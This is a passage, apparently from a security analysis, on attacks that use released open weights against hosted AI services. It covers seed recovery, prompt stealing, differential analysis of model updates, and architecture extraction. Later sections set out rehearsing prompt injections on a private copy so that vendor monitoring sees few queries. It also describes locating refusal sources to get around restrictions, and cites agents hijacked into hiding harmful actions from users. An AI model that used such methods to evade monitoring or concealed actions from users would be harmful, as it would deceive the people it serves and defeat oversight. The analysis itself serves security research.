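The reference software for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picks its seeds from that range. Other programs accept much longer seeds but create the noise on the CPU with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. There PyTorch uses MT19937, a version of the Mersenne Twister random number generator, and keeps only the last 32 bits of the seed, so seeds that differ by a multiple of 2³² produce the same noise.

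An attacker can recover the seed however carefully the software chooses it. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) reports that PyTorch normally takes its seeds from the operating system's source of randomness, which is hard to predict. But there are only 4.3 billion effective seeds, so an attacker can try them all instead of predicting the right one. On graphics processors, PyTorch uses a different generator, Philox.

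Mächtle and colleagues found the 32-bit limit in ComfyUI and InvokeAI, in the macOS version of AUTOMATIC1111, and in some configurations of Diffusers, Hugging Face's image generation library. Easy Diffusion instead chose seeds from too small a range.

#### Tests on published images

The researchers then collected 895 images made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 from CivitAI, a site where people share AI-generated pictures. The creators had posted their seeds, so the researchers could check the results. SeedSnitch picked the true seed from among 100,000 random alternatives for 95% of the images. It may have failed on the rest because people edited the pictures or used a different generator.

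In a separate test, SeedSnitch searched all 2³² seeds for 50 images whose noise was known to come from a main processor. It found all 50 seeds, taking about 140 minutes per image on two server processors. The paper's summary combines these results to claim that SeedSnitch can recover about 95% of the CivitAI seeds at 140 minutes each. That is a reasonable estimate, since about 95% of the seeds fell within the 32-bit range, but the researchers didn't run the full search on all 895 images.

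#### From the seed to the prompt

The seed matters to someone trying to copy an image's prompt because it strongly affects the picture. In a comparison across 1,000 prompts, changing the seed altered the compressed image about four times as much as changing one style phrase, such as "oil painting" or "cinematic lighting". An attacker who tests prompts with the wrong seed will therefore mostly measure the effect of the seed. To be good enough, an approximation of the noise generated from the seed would need an average squared difference from the true noise below about 0.1, but the best one the researchers could compute without the seed had a difference of 1.0.

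Their second tool, PromptPirate, uses the recovered seed to search for the style phrases:

1. Take a description of the main subject, either supplied or written by a captioning model.
2. Create 150 random combinations of 3 to 12 style phrases.
3. Generate an image from each combination with the recovered seed, and compare it with the target image.
4. Keep the best combinations, mix parts of them together, and make a few random changes.
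5. Repeat for 25 generations.

This takes about an hour per image. To judge the results, the researchers generated new images from the recovered prompts and used LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgements, to score their similarity to images from the true prompts. PromptPirate scored 0.52 when given the subject and 0.40 without it. The best earlier methods scored 0.47 and 0.37, so PromptPirate improved on them by 11% and 8%.

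Only part of that gain seems to come from the seed. When the researchers gave PromptPirate a wrong seed for 50 prompts, its scores fell by an average of 5%. A tool that keeps 95% of its performance without the right seed doesn't depend on it that heavily, though the researchers take the drop as proof that the right seed is essential. An older method, Prompt Stealer, recovered prompts closer in meaning to the originals than PromptPirate did. PromptPirate is better at reproducing how a picture looks, which is probably what someone copying a style wants.

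Image prompts have a market price. Mächtle and colleagues cite an estimate that the top 50 sellers on the marketplace PromptBase sold about 45,000 prompts for $186,525 over nine months in 2022. That is about four dollars each, so an attacker who spends more than three hours of computing on one image may not save much compared with buying the prompt.

#### How the maintainers responded

The researchers reported the weaknesses to the developers and waited 45 days before publishing. Hugging Face acknowledged the report on Diffusers, said it planned no immediate change, and left open the possibility of a fix in a future release. Easy Diffusion's developers discussed the problem and received more technical details. The other projects' developers had not replied when the paper appeared in 2025.

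There is no sign of a later fix, though a small project could change how it handles seeds without announcing it. In 2026, Prabhu and colleagues still listed MT19937 as PyTorch's generator for CPUs. The researchers propose using a cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed, but this would protect only new images. Anyone can still search for the seeds of images that are already public.

### Would this work against a hosted service?

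In principle, seed recovery requires access to both the service and the weights. The attacker needs the service's output and the probability of every token placed before the chosen one in the sampler's range from 0 to 1. The attacker can compute these probabilities from the weights, but can't get them from a service that returns only text.

None of these experiments attacked a hosted service. The researchers generated the texts with llama.cpp on their own machines, and the CivitAI images are ones people chose to share, many probably made at home. A vendor's service may differ in several ways that affect the search for the seed.

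#### A different sampler

Services that run vLLM use Gumbel-Max sampling, so there are no intervals to reconstruct. The attacker can still simulate the draws for each seed and count how often the simulated choice matches the text. Mächtle and colleagues say they confirmed this in an experiment but give no success rates or running times.

Each position uses a random number for every candidate token rather than a single number, which makes a simple search much slower. An attacker could probably avoid most of that work by comparing the chosen token with only a few likely alternatives, because a wrong seed will often select one of them instead.

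The attacker also has to reproduce the random number generator exactly, and knowing the name of its algorithm may not be enough. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) found significant inconsistencies between the versions of Philox in different Python libraries. Reproducing the generator is easier if the service uses unmodified open-source serving software, because the attacker can run the same code.

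#### A larger seed

On GPUs, PyTorch uses the 4x32 version of Philox, which can take a 64-bit key, as documentation for a watermarking feature in vLLM shows. If a service uses the full 64 bits for ordinary sampling, most attackers could not feasibly try every key, because one GPU would need more than 1,600 years at the speed of the text experiments.

Allowing long seeds doesn't help if people choose small numbers. The CivitAI seeds included a cluster of very low numbers, which users had apparently typed in by hand, and NVIDIA's sample request for its hosted DeepSeek model uses 42. An attacker would try such numbers first.

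Attackers may also be able to find a seed faster than by trying every one. Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage (2020), in *Seed-Recovery for PCG*, recovered the seed of NumPy's default generator in at most 20,000 processor-hours, even though the seed has at least 128 bits, too many to try every value. Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI*, report practical, low-cost attacks on Philox and on Threefry, another generator common in AI software.

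Attacks on a random number generator usually start from its raw output. A text gives much less information, showing only that each number fell within some interval or that one candidate token scored higher than the others. Philox's weaknesses therefore may not let an attacker recover a 64-bit seed from a chatbot's replies.

#### Shared computation

A service handles many requests at once, which causes rounding differences that can shift the edges of the intervals. The strict search, which discards a seed after one miss, could then lose the true seed. Counting hits is less sensitive to such errors. In the tests without the prompt, the researchers generated the texts on one type of processor and recovered the seeds on another, so the method tolerates some differences in hardware. It also worked when only two-thirds of the intervals were right, which suggests that a small difference in the weights'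 precision wouldn't prevent recovery.

A shared generator would be a bigger obstacle. If a service uses one generator for a whole batch of users, the random numbers behind a reply depend on how many other people were using the service and how long their replies were. The attacker would have to work out which numbers went to which reply, and the text study's method assumes that they all went to one text.

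#### Undisclosed settings and hidden text

Mächtle and colleagues assume that the person recovering the seed knows the sampling settings. Someone who doesn't know the temperature can estimate it from enough replies, but a top-p cutoff below 1 causes the skipped draws that make the search fail when the prompt is unknown. The researchers note that OpenAI, xAI and Mistral set top-p to 1 by default in their APIs. The operator of a chatbot website may use other settings and doesn't have to disclose them.

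A model with hidden reasoning uses up random numbers on reasoning tokens before it starts the visible answer, so the attacker would also have to guess where in the generator's sequence the answer begins. With 5,000 possible starting points, the 12-second search would take almost 17 hours, which is still feasible for a 32-bit seed. Distinguishing between the larger number of combinations would require only about 15 extra tokens in the ideal case of 0.8 bits per token. But the attacker would also have to compute the intervals without seeing the reasoning, and nobody has measured how much this would reduce accuracy.

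Together, these differences mean the attack as it stands would probably not work on a large commercial chatbot. It looks more practical against a small website that runs an open model in llama.cpp with default settings.

### What an attacker could do with a seed

An attacker who has the seed, weights, prompt and settings can regenerate a reply, apart from rounding differences. A match would be strong evidence that this model produced the text. Recovering the seed could also help customers check a hosting company, because the most sensitive check normally requires a shared seed, and they would no longer have to ask for it.

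A seed could also make it easier to test a guessed prompt. Likelihood scoring uses only the width of each token's interval, but an attacker with the seed can also check whether the random number fell inside that interval. Suppose prompt A gives "sofa" the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 and prompt B gives it 0.4 to 0.7. The token has a probability of 0.3 under both, so its likelihood can't distinguish them. If the seed produces 0.75 for that token, only prompt A would have led to "sofa".

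These differences add up quickly. If prompt B's intervals cover 98% of the true ones on average, B has about a 2% chance of passing 200 such tests and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 500. The tests might even distinguish two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, which likelihood scoring does badly. On a live service, an attacker would have to allow for rounding and count failed tests instead of rejecting a prompt after the first failure. The text study didn't test any of this, and knowing the seed doesn't help an attacker choose which prompts to try.

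The text study has the most direct consequences for hidden messaging. Several systems for hiding messages in a model's output, including Discop and SparSamp, rely on a secret seed that the sender and recipient share. Some of their security arguments are unclear about whether an eavesdropper knows the prompt. Mächtle and colleagues conclude that keeping the prompt secret probably won't protect the seed, at least when top-p is 1. They didn't attack any of these systems, and their search would fail against a long enough seed, but a designer should assume that the eavesdropper has both the model and the prompt.

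Their own 32-bit channel has the same weakness, since anyone with the model may be able to recover the seed. If the sender encrypts the message first, an eavesdropper who recovers the seed gets a number that looks like any other random seed, and can't tell from it that a message was sent.

A recovered seed doesn't reveal anything about the weights or other users' conversations. It also doesn't help predict the next reply if the service chooses a new, unpredictable seed for each request. An outsider can't use it to control what the model writes. The attack in *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does control the output, but it requires tampering with the service's own software.

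## When the service runs an unreleased relative of the released model

Prompt scoring and seed recovery work best when the service runs the model the vendor published, but it often runs a different one. DeepSeek retrained a hosted model in July 2026 without changing its architecture, and OpenAI serves closed models that share a tokenizer with gpt-oss. In both cases, the vendor also has to keep secret the training that makes the hosted model differ from the released one.

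An attacker can use the released weights as a baseline for finding what changed in the unreleased model. The statistical tests covered earlier can show that two models differ. With differential analysis, the attacker also tries to find out what one model learned that the other didn't.

### Text that became more likely

Training a model on a document makes the model more likely to produce the document's wording. If a phrase is much more likely under the new version of a model than under the old one, the vendor probably added training text that contains the phrase or something close to it.

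Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, turned this idea into a search. Their differential score adds up how much the probability of each token rose, given the tokens before it:

DS(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ) = Σᵢ [ *p*_new(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁) − *p*_old(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁) ]

The differential score adds up the increases in each token's probability, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5. A relative version divides each increase by the old probability, which gives more weight to tokens that used to be rare. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the three tokens of a project's code name had probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.05 in the old model and have 0.05, 0.60 and 0.90 in the new one. The differential score is 0.049 + 0.58 + 0.85, or about 1.48. The relative score is 49 + 29 + 17 = 95. Over half of it comes from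 the first token, which is still unlikely but is fifty times more likely than it was in the old model.

A score means little by itself, so the researchers define a differential rank, the number of phrases of the same length that score higher. The most exposed phrase has rank 0. Computing the rank exactly would mean scoring every possible phrase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ phrases of five tokens. The researchers instead approximate it with beam search, which extends only the highest-scoring phrases at each length. The search starts with all one-token phrases, keeps the best 5,000 two-token phrases, then the best 2,500 three-token phrases, and so on.

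#### Planted phrases

To test the search, the researchers planted made-up phrases in the training data of small language models and trained each model with and without them. In a model trained on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, a five-word phrase of rare words scored 2.83 after five insertions. "NASA used deadly carbon devices", which mixes rare and common words, scored 0.23 after five insertions and 3.04 after fifty. For most combinations of phrase and number of insertions, the planted phrase ranked first in a search that started with no hints about it.

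#### Real messages

They then added messages from a newsgroup to the Reddit data. After an update with hockey discussions, the top phrases included some noise, such as "Covering yourself basically means", but a reader could tell what the new data was about from others, such as "Minnesota North Stars playoff" and "Overtime no scoring chance".

The old model's contribution is clearest in an example from a newsgroup on the Middle East, whose messages contained the phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" six times. When the researchers compared the old and new models and prompted the search with "Turkey", the phrase ranked second. Using the new model alone, they couldn't find it in the top 10,000 results, and they had to supply "Turkey searched an" before it reached the top 100. Comparing the models doesn't always help this much. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which occurred twice,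 ranked near the top only when the attacker already had five of its six words.

The search can also produce phrases that nobody wrote. In the same experiment, "Saudi troops surrounded village" scored well but appears nowhere in the newsgroup. The nearest match there is "our troops surrounded village". An attacker who finds a sentence this way has learned a topic but should doubt the details.

#### Deleted data

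Comparing two versions of a model can also reveal data that was deleted. If a person asks a company to delete their data and the company retrains without it, the deleted text becomes less likely under the new model, and anyone with both versions can search for text whose probability fell. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that honouring such a request can expose the data it was meant to protect. They worry about users who are slow to install an update, but with open weights the old version remains available permanently.

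#### Does it need the service?

If the vendor publishes both versions, an attacker can compare them on their own hardware without the service. The attack counts as paired access only while the newer version is available solely through the service, as DeepSeek's latest V4 Pro briefly was in August.

The 2020 study considers this arrangement, with a public base model and an API that returns only the *k* most likely tokens of the updated model. As *k* fell, the phrases that the search found looked less like the private data and more like ordinary Reddit text. The attack also weakens when the attacker lacks an intermediate version. When the researchers trained a model further on other data after it had seen a planted phrase, the phrase's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26.

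The models in these experiments are tiny by today's standards, and the updates consist of plain text. The later stages of a vendor's training may include reinforcement learning, which may leave no sentences to recover.

### Amplifying the difference

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, tested a related method on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of searching for phrases that score well, they make the model write them. At each step they combine the two models' log-probabilities:

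score(token) = (1 + β) log *p*_new − β log *p*_old

With β = 1, if the new model gives a token twice the probability that the old model does, the method doubles the new model's probability for that token before rescaling. To avoid nonsense, it considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the new model's most likely token. It starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In", without the formatting that marks a conversation for a chat model. The output then tends to drift towards whatever the new model's recent training emphasised.

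The test models had learned sets of false facts from synthetic documents on five subjects, including baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. For each of 20 combinations of model and subject, the researchers generated 50 texts, then used language models to summarise them and grade the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the planted facts. The method averaged 4 or more in 16 of the 20 cases.

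Setting β to 0 removes the comparison with the old model, which helps show how much the comparison contributes. The smallest Gemma model still averaged 3.71, so a good deal of the planted material came out without the comparison. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged only 1.82, against 4.36 with the comparison and better-chosen settings. The Qwen result seems more relevant, since vendors' hosted models are usually large.

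The method also recovered a detail nobody had meant to plant, a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appeared repeatedly, as a baking researcher in one model's texts and a drug regulator in another's, because the language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name across unrelated subjects. On four subjects, she appeared in between a quarter and just over half of the documents. On the fifth, baking, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the generated texts, so a detail's frequency in generated texts is a poor guide to its frequency in the training documents.

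Two other methods compare models more directly. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts the old model's raw token scores from the new model's over many texts and ranks the tokens whose scores rose most. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' internal values to infer the subject of the training. The second method needs both models' weights, and an attacker doesn't have the hosted model's. Brzozowski and colleagues found that even with this access it did worse than their own method, with an average grade of 2.42. Internal values apparently aren't essential for inferring the subject of training, though all these tests involved narrow training on a few subjects, which is much easier to identify than a vendor's broad training mixture.

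### When one record changes

An update may also change a record already in the training data. In *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023) trained small classifiers on census and loan data, changed one person's marital status or home state, and retrained. The attacker, who knows everything else about the person, tries each possible value on both the old and new models and guesses that the new value is the one for which confidence in the correct label rose most.

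| Change to one record | Correct guesses, new version only | Correct guesses, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 12% | 32% |
| Married to separated | 51% | 43% |
| California to New York | 0% | 6% |
| California to South Dakota | 0% | 65% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for marital status and about 2% for states. In the one row where the old version didn't help, the attack using only the new version guessed "separated" for 37% of all records, so it was bound to do well on people who had separated. Rare values were the most exposed, as the South Dakota result shows. Repeating the same change across records also helped the attacker. When 100 borrowers moved from California to New York in the same update, success rose from 6% to 48%.

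These models predict a yes-or-no label from a row of data and are far smaller than a chatbot. The study supports the general claim that two versions of a model reveal more than one does, but it provides little evidence of how strong the effect would be in a language model.

### Private layers on a public base

Many companies add a small private part to a public model instead of training a whole model themselves. The attacker then has everything except the private part, so there is much less left to recover.

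#### A private last layer

In the simplest case the private part is one layer at the end. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, attacked text classifiers built on BERT, a public model that converts a text into a list *y* of 768 numbers. The private layer multiplies *y* by a row of weights *a*ᵢ for each label and adds a constant *b*ᵢ. If the API returns log-probabilities, the attacker can subtract one label's from another's:

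log *p*ᵢ − log *p*₁ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*₁) · *y* + (*b*ᵢ − *b*₁)

The attacker gets the left side from the API and computes *y* by running BERT locally. The unknowns are 768 weight differences and one constant, so 769 different queries give enough equations to solve for them. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, 769 ordinary reviews were enough. They did not look suspicious as queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every test input.

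The attack depends on the vendor leaving BERT's layers unchanged. When the researchers trained those layers too, the attacker's *y* was slightly wrong, and agreement fell to 83% on film reviews. It fell to 44% on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. Vendors have a good reason to train BERT's layers, because doing so raised the film-review classifier's accuracy from 75% to 91%.

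The same equations would recover a chatbot's new output layer if the vendor had changed nothing else. The final stages of training normally change much more than that, so the attack seems to apply mainly to classifiers customised by retraining only the output layer.

#### Adapters

A more common private part is an adapter. The best-known kind, LoRA, leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

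*W*′ = *W* + *AB*ᵀ

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, in which *A* and *B* have 16 columns each, holds about 131,000. Different pairs of *A* and *B* can give the same product, and quite different adapters can behave alike on the inputs an attacker tries, so the attacker's task is not simply to find those 131,000 numbers.

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, sent the same inputs to a service with a private adapter and to a local copy of the public base model, subtracted one set of scores from the other, and trained a classifier on summaries of the differences. The classifier identified the type of adapter for 21 of 24 test services in one setting and 8 of 12 in another, both better than chance. It placed the adapter's rank in the right broad range 8 out of 9 times for two combinations of base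 model and task. For a third combination it was right only 4 out of 9 times, which could be luck.

Its most useful result for an attacker or an auditor is a way to tell whether two services with the same base model and type of adapter run the same private version. When set to catch 95% of true matches, the method also wrongly matched 10% of pairs from separate training runs. That error rate is rough because the test used only five held-out services.

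Knowing the adapter's structure didn't help to copy it. A copy trained with the inferred structure reached an accuracy of 0.356, while a copy made by ordinary distillation and then converted to an adapter reached 0.517, though it took over four times as much compute to train. *StolenLoRA* (2025) uses distillation to copy adapted image classifiers, querying them with synthetic pictures. It reports good results even when the attacker starts from a different base model. If so, the attacker gains little from the vendor's release.

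### What the service has to return

Most of these attacks need more than text from the service. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a logprob only for the token the model produced, and no longer let callers bias the scores. The table compares this access with what each method used in its tests.

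| Method | Needed from the hosted model | From a typical chatbot API today |
|---|---|---|
| Differential score | Probabilities of all tokens after any text | No |
| Contrastive decoding | Probabilities at every step, without chat formatting | No |
| Changed records | Confidence in the correct label | Not applicable, since a chatbot has no fixed labels |
| Private last layer | Logprobs of every label | Not applicable, for the same reason |
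| Type and identity of an adapter | Scores for all or the top few options | No |

Yao and colleagues tried their method on services that return only labels or free text, and the results were close to chance.

Some APIs return more logprobs than is typical. DeepSeek's offered 20 per position in 2024, which might be enough for a version of contrastive decoding. The method ignores tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top one, and once a sentence is under way, often fewer than 20 tokens remain. The attacker would have to choose each token and send the extended text back to get logprobs for the next, so 50 texts of 300 tokens each would take up to 15,000 calls. They would also need an endpoint that continues raw text. Nobody seems to have tried this on a live service.

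An attacker can compare the two models even if the service returns only one logprob per token. The service writes a reply and reports how likely each token was, and the attacker uses a private copy of the released model to compute how likely the same tokens are under that model. Large gaps show where the two models disagree. This method only covers text that the service will write, whereas the 2020 search could find phrases that neither model would normally produce.

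A hidden system prompt confounds all of these comparisons because it makes its own subject matter more probable, just as training does. An attacker studying a bank's chatbot might mistake the effect of an instruction to talk about overdrafts for evidence of private training data about them. As with the statistical tests, the attacker can avoid this by using the developer API with an empty system prompt.

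### Finding where a restriction sits

One comparison needs nothing but text. If a chatbot refuses a question, the refusal may come from the model's training, from the operator's system prompt, or from a filter outside the model. Asking the same question of the website, the developer API and a private copy can separate these:

- If all three refuse, the restriction is probably in the released weights.
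- If the website refuses and the other two answer, the operator probably added something to the website, such as an instruction or a filter. An answer that appears and then vanishes points to a filter on the output.
- If the website and the API refuse and the private copy answers, the vendor may have trained the hosted model further, or it may run a filter on both services.

The private copy also helps to rule out chance. Suppose the copy refuses the question in one out of ten attempts, and the website refuses it 20 times in a row. If the website were running the released model with the same input, the probability of that would be 10⁻²⁰.

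The comparison fails if the website and the API run different versions, as DeepSeek's did after its July update. It also can't distinguish the last two explanations in the third case without further evidence, such as a refusal marker from the API or a refusal worded identically every time. This transparency helps users and researchers, but it also shows someone trying to get around a restriction which part of the system to work on.

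### The gpt-oss weights and GPT-5

An unreleased relative is harder to attack than a retrained version of the released model, because the attacker doesn't have the weights of an earlier version. In the best-known attempt to learn about such a relative from a release, a researcher used the gpt-oss weights in September 2025 to look for traces of GPT-5's training data.

#### Sorting tokens by size

OpenAI's models since GPT-4o use essentially the same tokenizer, so a token found in gpt-oss should also exist in GPT-5. For each token, a model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the token in the input. The researcher computed the length, or norm, of each embedding in gpt-oss. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, so an embedding of (3, 4) has a norm of 5.

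About 936 tokens had low norms, around 2. They were mostly reserved tokens and fragments of characters that rarely stand alone. The researcher concluded that these tokens never occurred in training and that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, had reduced their norms. If so, someone who knew the learning rate could use the norms to estimate how many training steps OpenAI took. But a row that starts small and is never updated also stays small, even with little or no decay. Low norms are therefore reasonable evidence that a token went unused, but they are not a reliable measure of how long training lasted.

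Common English tokens such as " accordingly" and " code" had the highest norms, near 245. Among non-English tokens, Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites had the highest norms, mostly between 195 and 214. The researcher found this puzzling, since the norms of rare tokens should have shrunk too, and left it unexplained.

Some of these tokens behaved strangely in GPT-5. When the researcher asked it to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it output a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

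#### Asking the models what the tokens mean

The researcher took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language. The models were GPT-5, its two smaller versions and both gpt-oss models, and each got every question four times. The reasoning behind the test goes like this:

1. A model receives a token as a single number and can't see the characters in it.
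2. It can therefore translate the token only if training connected that number with a meaning.
3. GPT-5 translates some of these tokens correctly.
4. Therefore those tokens occurred in GPT-5's training data.

In the published 49-row table, GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 tokens and never on 19. The tokens it recognised included the name of a Chinese patriotic website and several phrases typical of adult sites. The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from such sites, and that the tokens it didn't recognise were probably not in the training data.

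The first conclusion is fairly strong, in a narrow sense. It is hard to see how a model could translate an unfamiliar number correctly four times out of four. But the argument requires the phrase to reach GPT-5 as one token, because a model that receives it in smaller pieces can read it. The researcher recommends checking this with a public tokenizer tool, but that tool can't show how OpenAI's servers split the phrase.

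The second conclusion is much weaker. A model that recognises a token half the time still has a 6% chance of failing four times in a row, and one that recognises it 30% of the time has a 24% chance. One phrase appears in two rows of the table, and GPT-5 got it right two or three times in one row and never in the other, though these may be two tokens that look alike in print. The model's ability also matters, since small differences in training data can't easily explain why GPT-5 scored four out of four on 18 tokens and GPT-5 mini did so on only 4. If the two were trained on similar data, mini must have seen many tokens that it fails to recognise.

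#### What the control shows

Claude 4 answered every question correctly, so GPT-5's failures weren't due to impossible questions. But Anthropic's models use a different tokenizer and presumably read the phrases as ordinary tokens. This control therefore can't measure how often a model gets a token right without having seen it, which the main claim depends on. A model with public training data, such as OLMo, would be a better control because one could compare its answers with how often each token occurred in that data.

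#### Where the phrases came from

A model's recognising a phrase doesn't show where it learned the phrase. The researcher counted search results for the tokens on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a rank correlation of 0.448 between the number of results and the number of correct answers (1 would mean that the two orderings match perfectly). But GitHub hosts both spam and lists of phrases that moderators want to block, and a model could learn an adult site's name from either. The researcher acknowledges that the correlation may also mean only that phrases common on GitHub are common everywhere.

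After GPT-4o came out, journalists and Chinese bloggers wrote about the odd phrases in its tokenizer. A later model could also have learned the tokens, along with explanations of them, from those articles. In that case, the phrases would still have been in the training data, but their presence would not show whether OpenAI's filters had let adult websites through.

#### How much the weights helped

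The researcher learned about GPT-5 by querying it, and used the gpt-oss weights to choose which 50 tokens to ask about. This reduced the work to 200 questions per model. Without the weights, someone could put all 200,000 or so tokens to the API four times each, or read through the Chinese entries in the public tokenizer and pick out the strange ones, as others had already done with GPT-4o. So the release shortened the search and may have suggested where to look, but the same result was available without it.

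This is also a single researcher's work on one type of token, with few repeats. It is good evidence that OpenAI's closed and open models were trained on some of the same junk text. Nobody has used the gpt-oss weights to recover a closed model's private documents, and there is no obvious way to do so with this method, because it works only on strings that are single tokens.

### Learning a closed model's architecture without a release

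Outsiders have learned more precise facts about closed models using only an API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the width (the number of values in the hidden state) of several OpenAI models.

Their method relies on the same redundancy that makes prompt inversion from logprobs cheaper. A model with a width of 2,048 computes tens of thousands of token scores from 2,048 numbers. If an attacker collects the full set of scores for more than 2,048 prompts, every set after the first 2,048 is a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of sets collected before this starts is the width. The same calculation gives the model's last layer, up to a change of coordinates that the attacker can't undo.

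For under $20, the researchers extracted the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

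Ellis and colleagues' NightVision attack works under the tighter rules. It sends prompts that mix unlikely characters, such as emoji, Braille and Hebrew letters, which spread the model's probabilities so widely that almost any token may come next. It samples each prompt up to a million times and keeps the tokens that appear under many prompts, along with the one logprob the API reports for each. It puts these logprobs in a table, from which it can estimate the model's width much as before.

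It then estimates the number of layers, *L*, from how long the service takes to respond to long inputs:

time ≈ β · *L* · ℓ² · *d* + α

Here ℓ is the length of the input, *d* is the width, and α and β are constants that the attacker measures on open models.

On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. A useful estimate of the width typically took around 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, whereas anyone can read a released model's width in its files.

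NightVision needs open models for its timing step, but they don't have to come from the vendor it targets. When the researchers plotted time against size, most of the tested models followed the same line, but the Qwen3.5 family needed a separate one. A vendor's own released models might therefore be the best ones to calibrate on, if its closed models share their design and run on similar hardware. Ellis and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave the problem of identifying a target's family to future work.

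## Preparing inputs on a private copy before sending them to the service

Besides learning what the vendor keeps secret, an attacker can use released weights to make the hosted service misbehave. Anyone with a private copy can test inputs on it unseen, as often as their hardware allows, and send the service only the ones that worked. Tests on the service itself cost money, run into usage limits and leave a record.

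Someone who only wants text that the model normally refuses to write has little reason to prepare inputs for the service, because they can remove the safety training from their own copy. Testing inputs on a private copy first matters when the target is the service or its users. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent follows them while working for someone else. The victim uses the hosted model, so the attack has to work there too. Other attackers may want to run up the service's computing bill or make its safety filter block harmless material.

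### Counting the queries

Suppose, as an invented example, that one input in 10,000 makes the service misbehave. An attacker who tries inputs directly on the service will need 10,000 queries on average. If the attacker searches on a private copy instead, and one in five of the inputs that work there also works on the service (a carry-over rate of 20%), the attacker needs to send the service only about five queries.

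The table shows what happens as the carry-over rate falls. The last column assumes that the vendor's monitoring flags one in 100 of these queries.

| Carry-over rate | Average queries to the service | Average private trials | Chance that the vendor flags none of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 50,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 200,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | Under 0.01% |
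| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | Practically zero |

In the last row, rehearsal does not help, because the attacker sends as many queries as they would without a private copy. Rehearsal reduces the number of queries only if the carry-over rate is higher than the success rate of untested inputs.

Rehearsal doesn't necessarily save money. Even in the top row, the attacker runs 50,000 private trials to avoid 10,000 queries, so rehearsal costs five times as much if a trial costs the same in both places. Its main advantage in this example is that the vendor sees almost nothing. But an attacker with the weights can also search more efficiently than by trying inputs at random. Zingg and colleagues report that white-box attacks can outperform the best black-box ones, and that finding a weakness in a language model currently depends mainly on how much computing power someone will use.

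The calculation also treats each query as an independent attempt. If a filter blocks five inputs for the same reason, a sixth of the same kind will probably fail too.

One success in 10,000 may be too pessimistic for a skilled attacker. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios, its reply to the user also hid what had happened. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about one attempt in 200 and one in 12. With a carry-over rate of one in five, rehearsal would cut 200 queries to five, but it would only cut 12 to five. An attacker gains most from rehearsal when the service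 is hard to break. (The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.)

### What changes the carry-over rate

#### The same model

The carry-over rate should be highest when the service runs the released weights unchanged, which an attacker can check with the statistical tests described earlier. Even then it may be well below 100%, because a model's output varies randomly between runs. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same models, many failed. The Claude and GPT models were among the more consistent, with at least half of the repeated attacks on them succeeding.

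#### Later training

Further training of the service's model can sharply reduce how often inputs prepared on a private copy work against it. *Snare* (2026) prepared inputs on three families of open models, then tested them on versions of the same models with a small defensive adapter added. The success rate fell to zero. Those adapters were trained specifically to resist this kind of attack, so an ordinary update would presumably have less effect.

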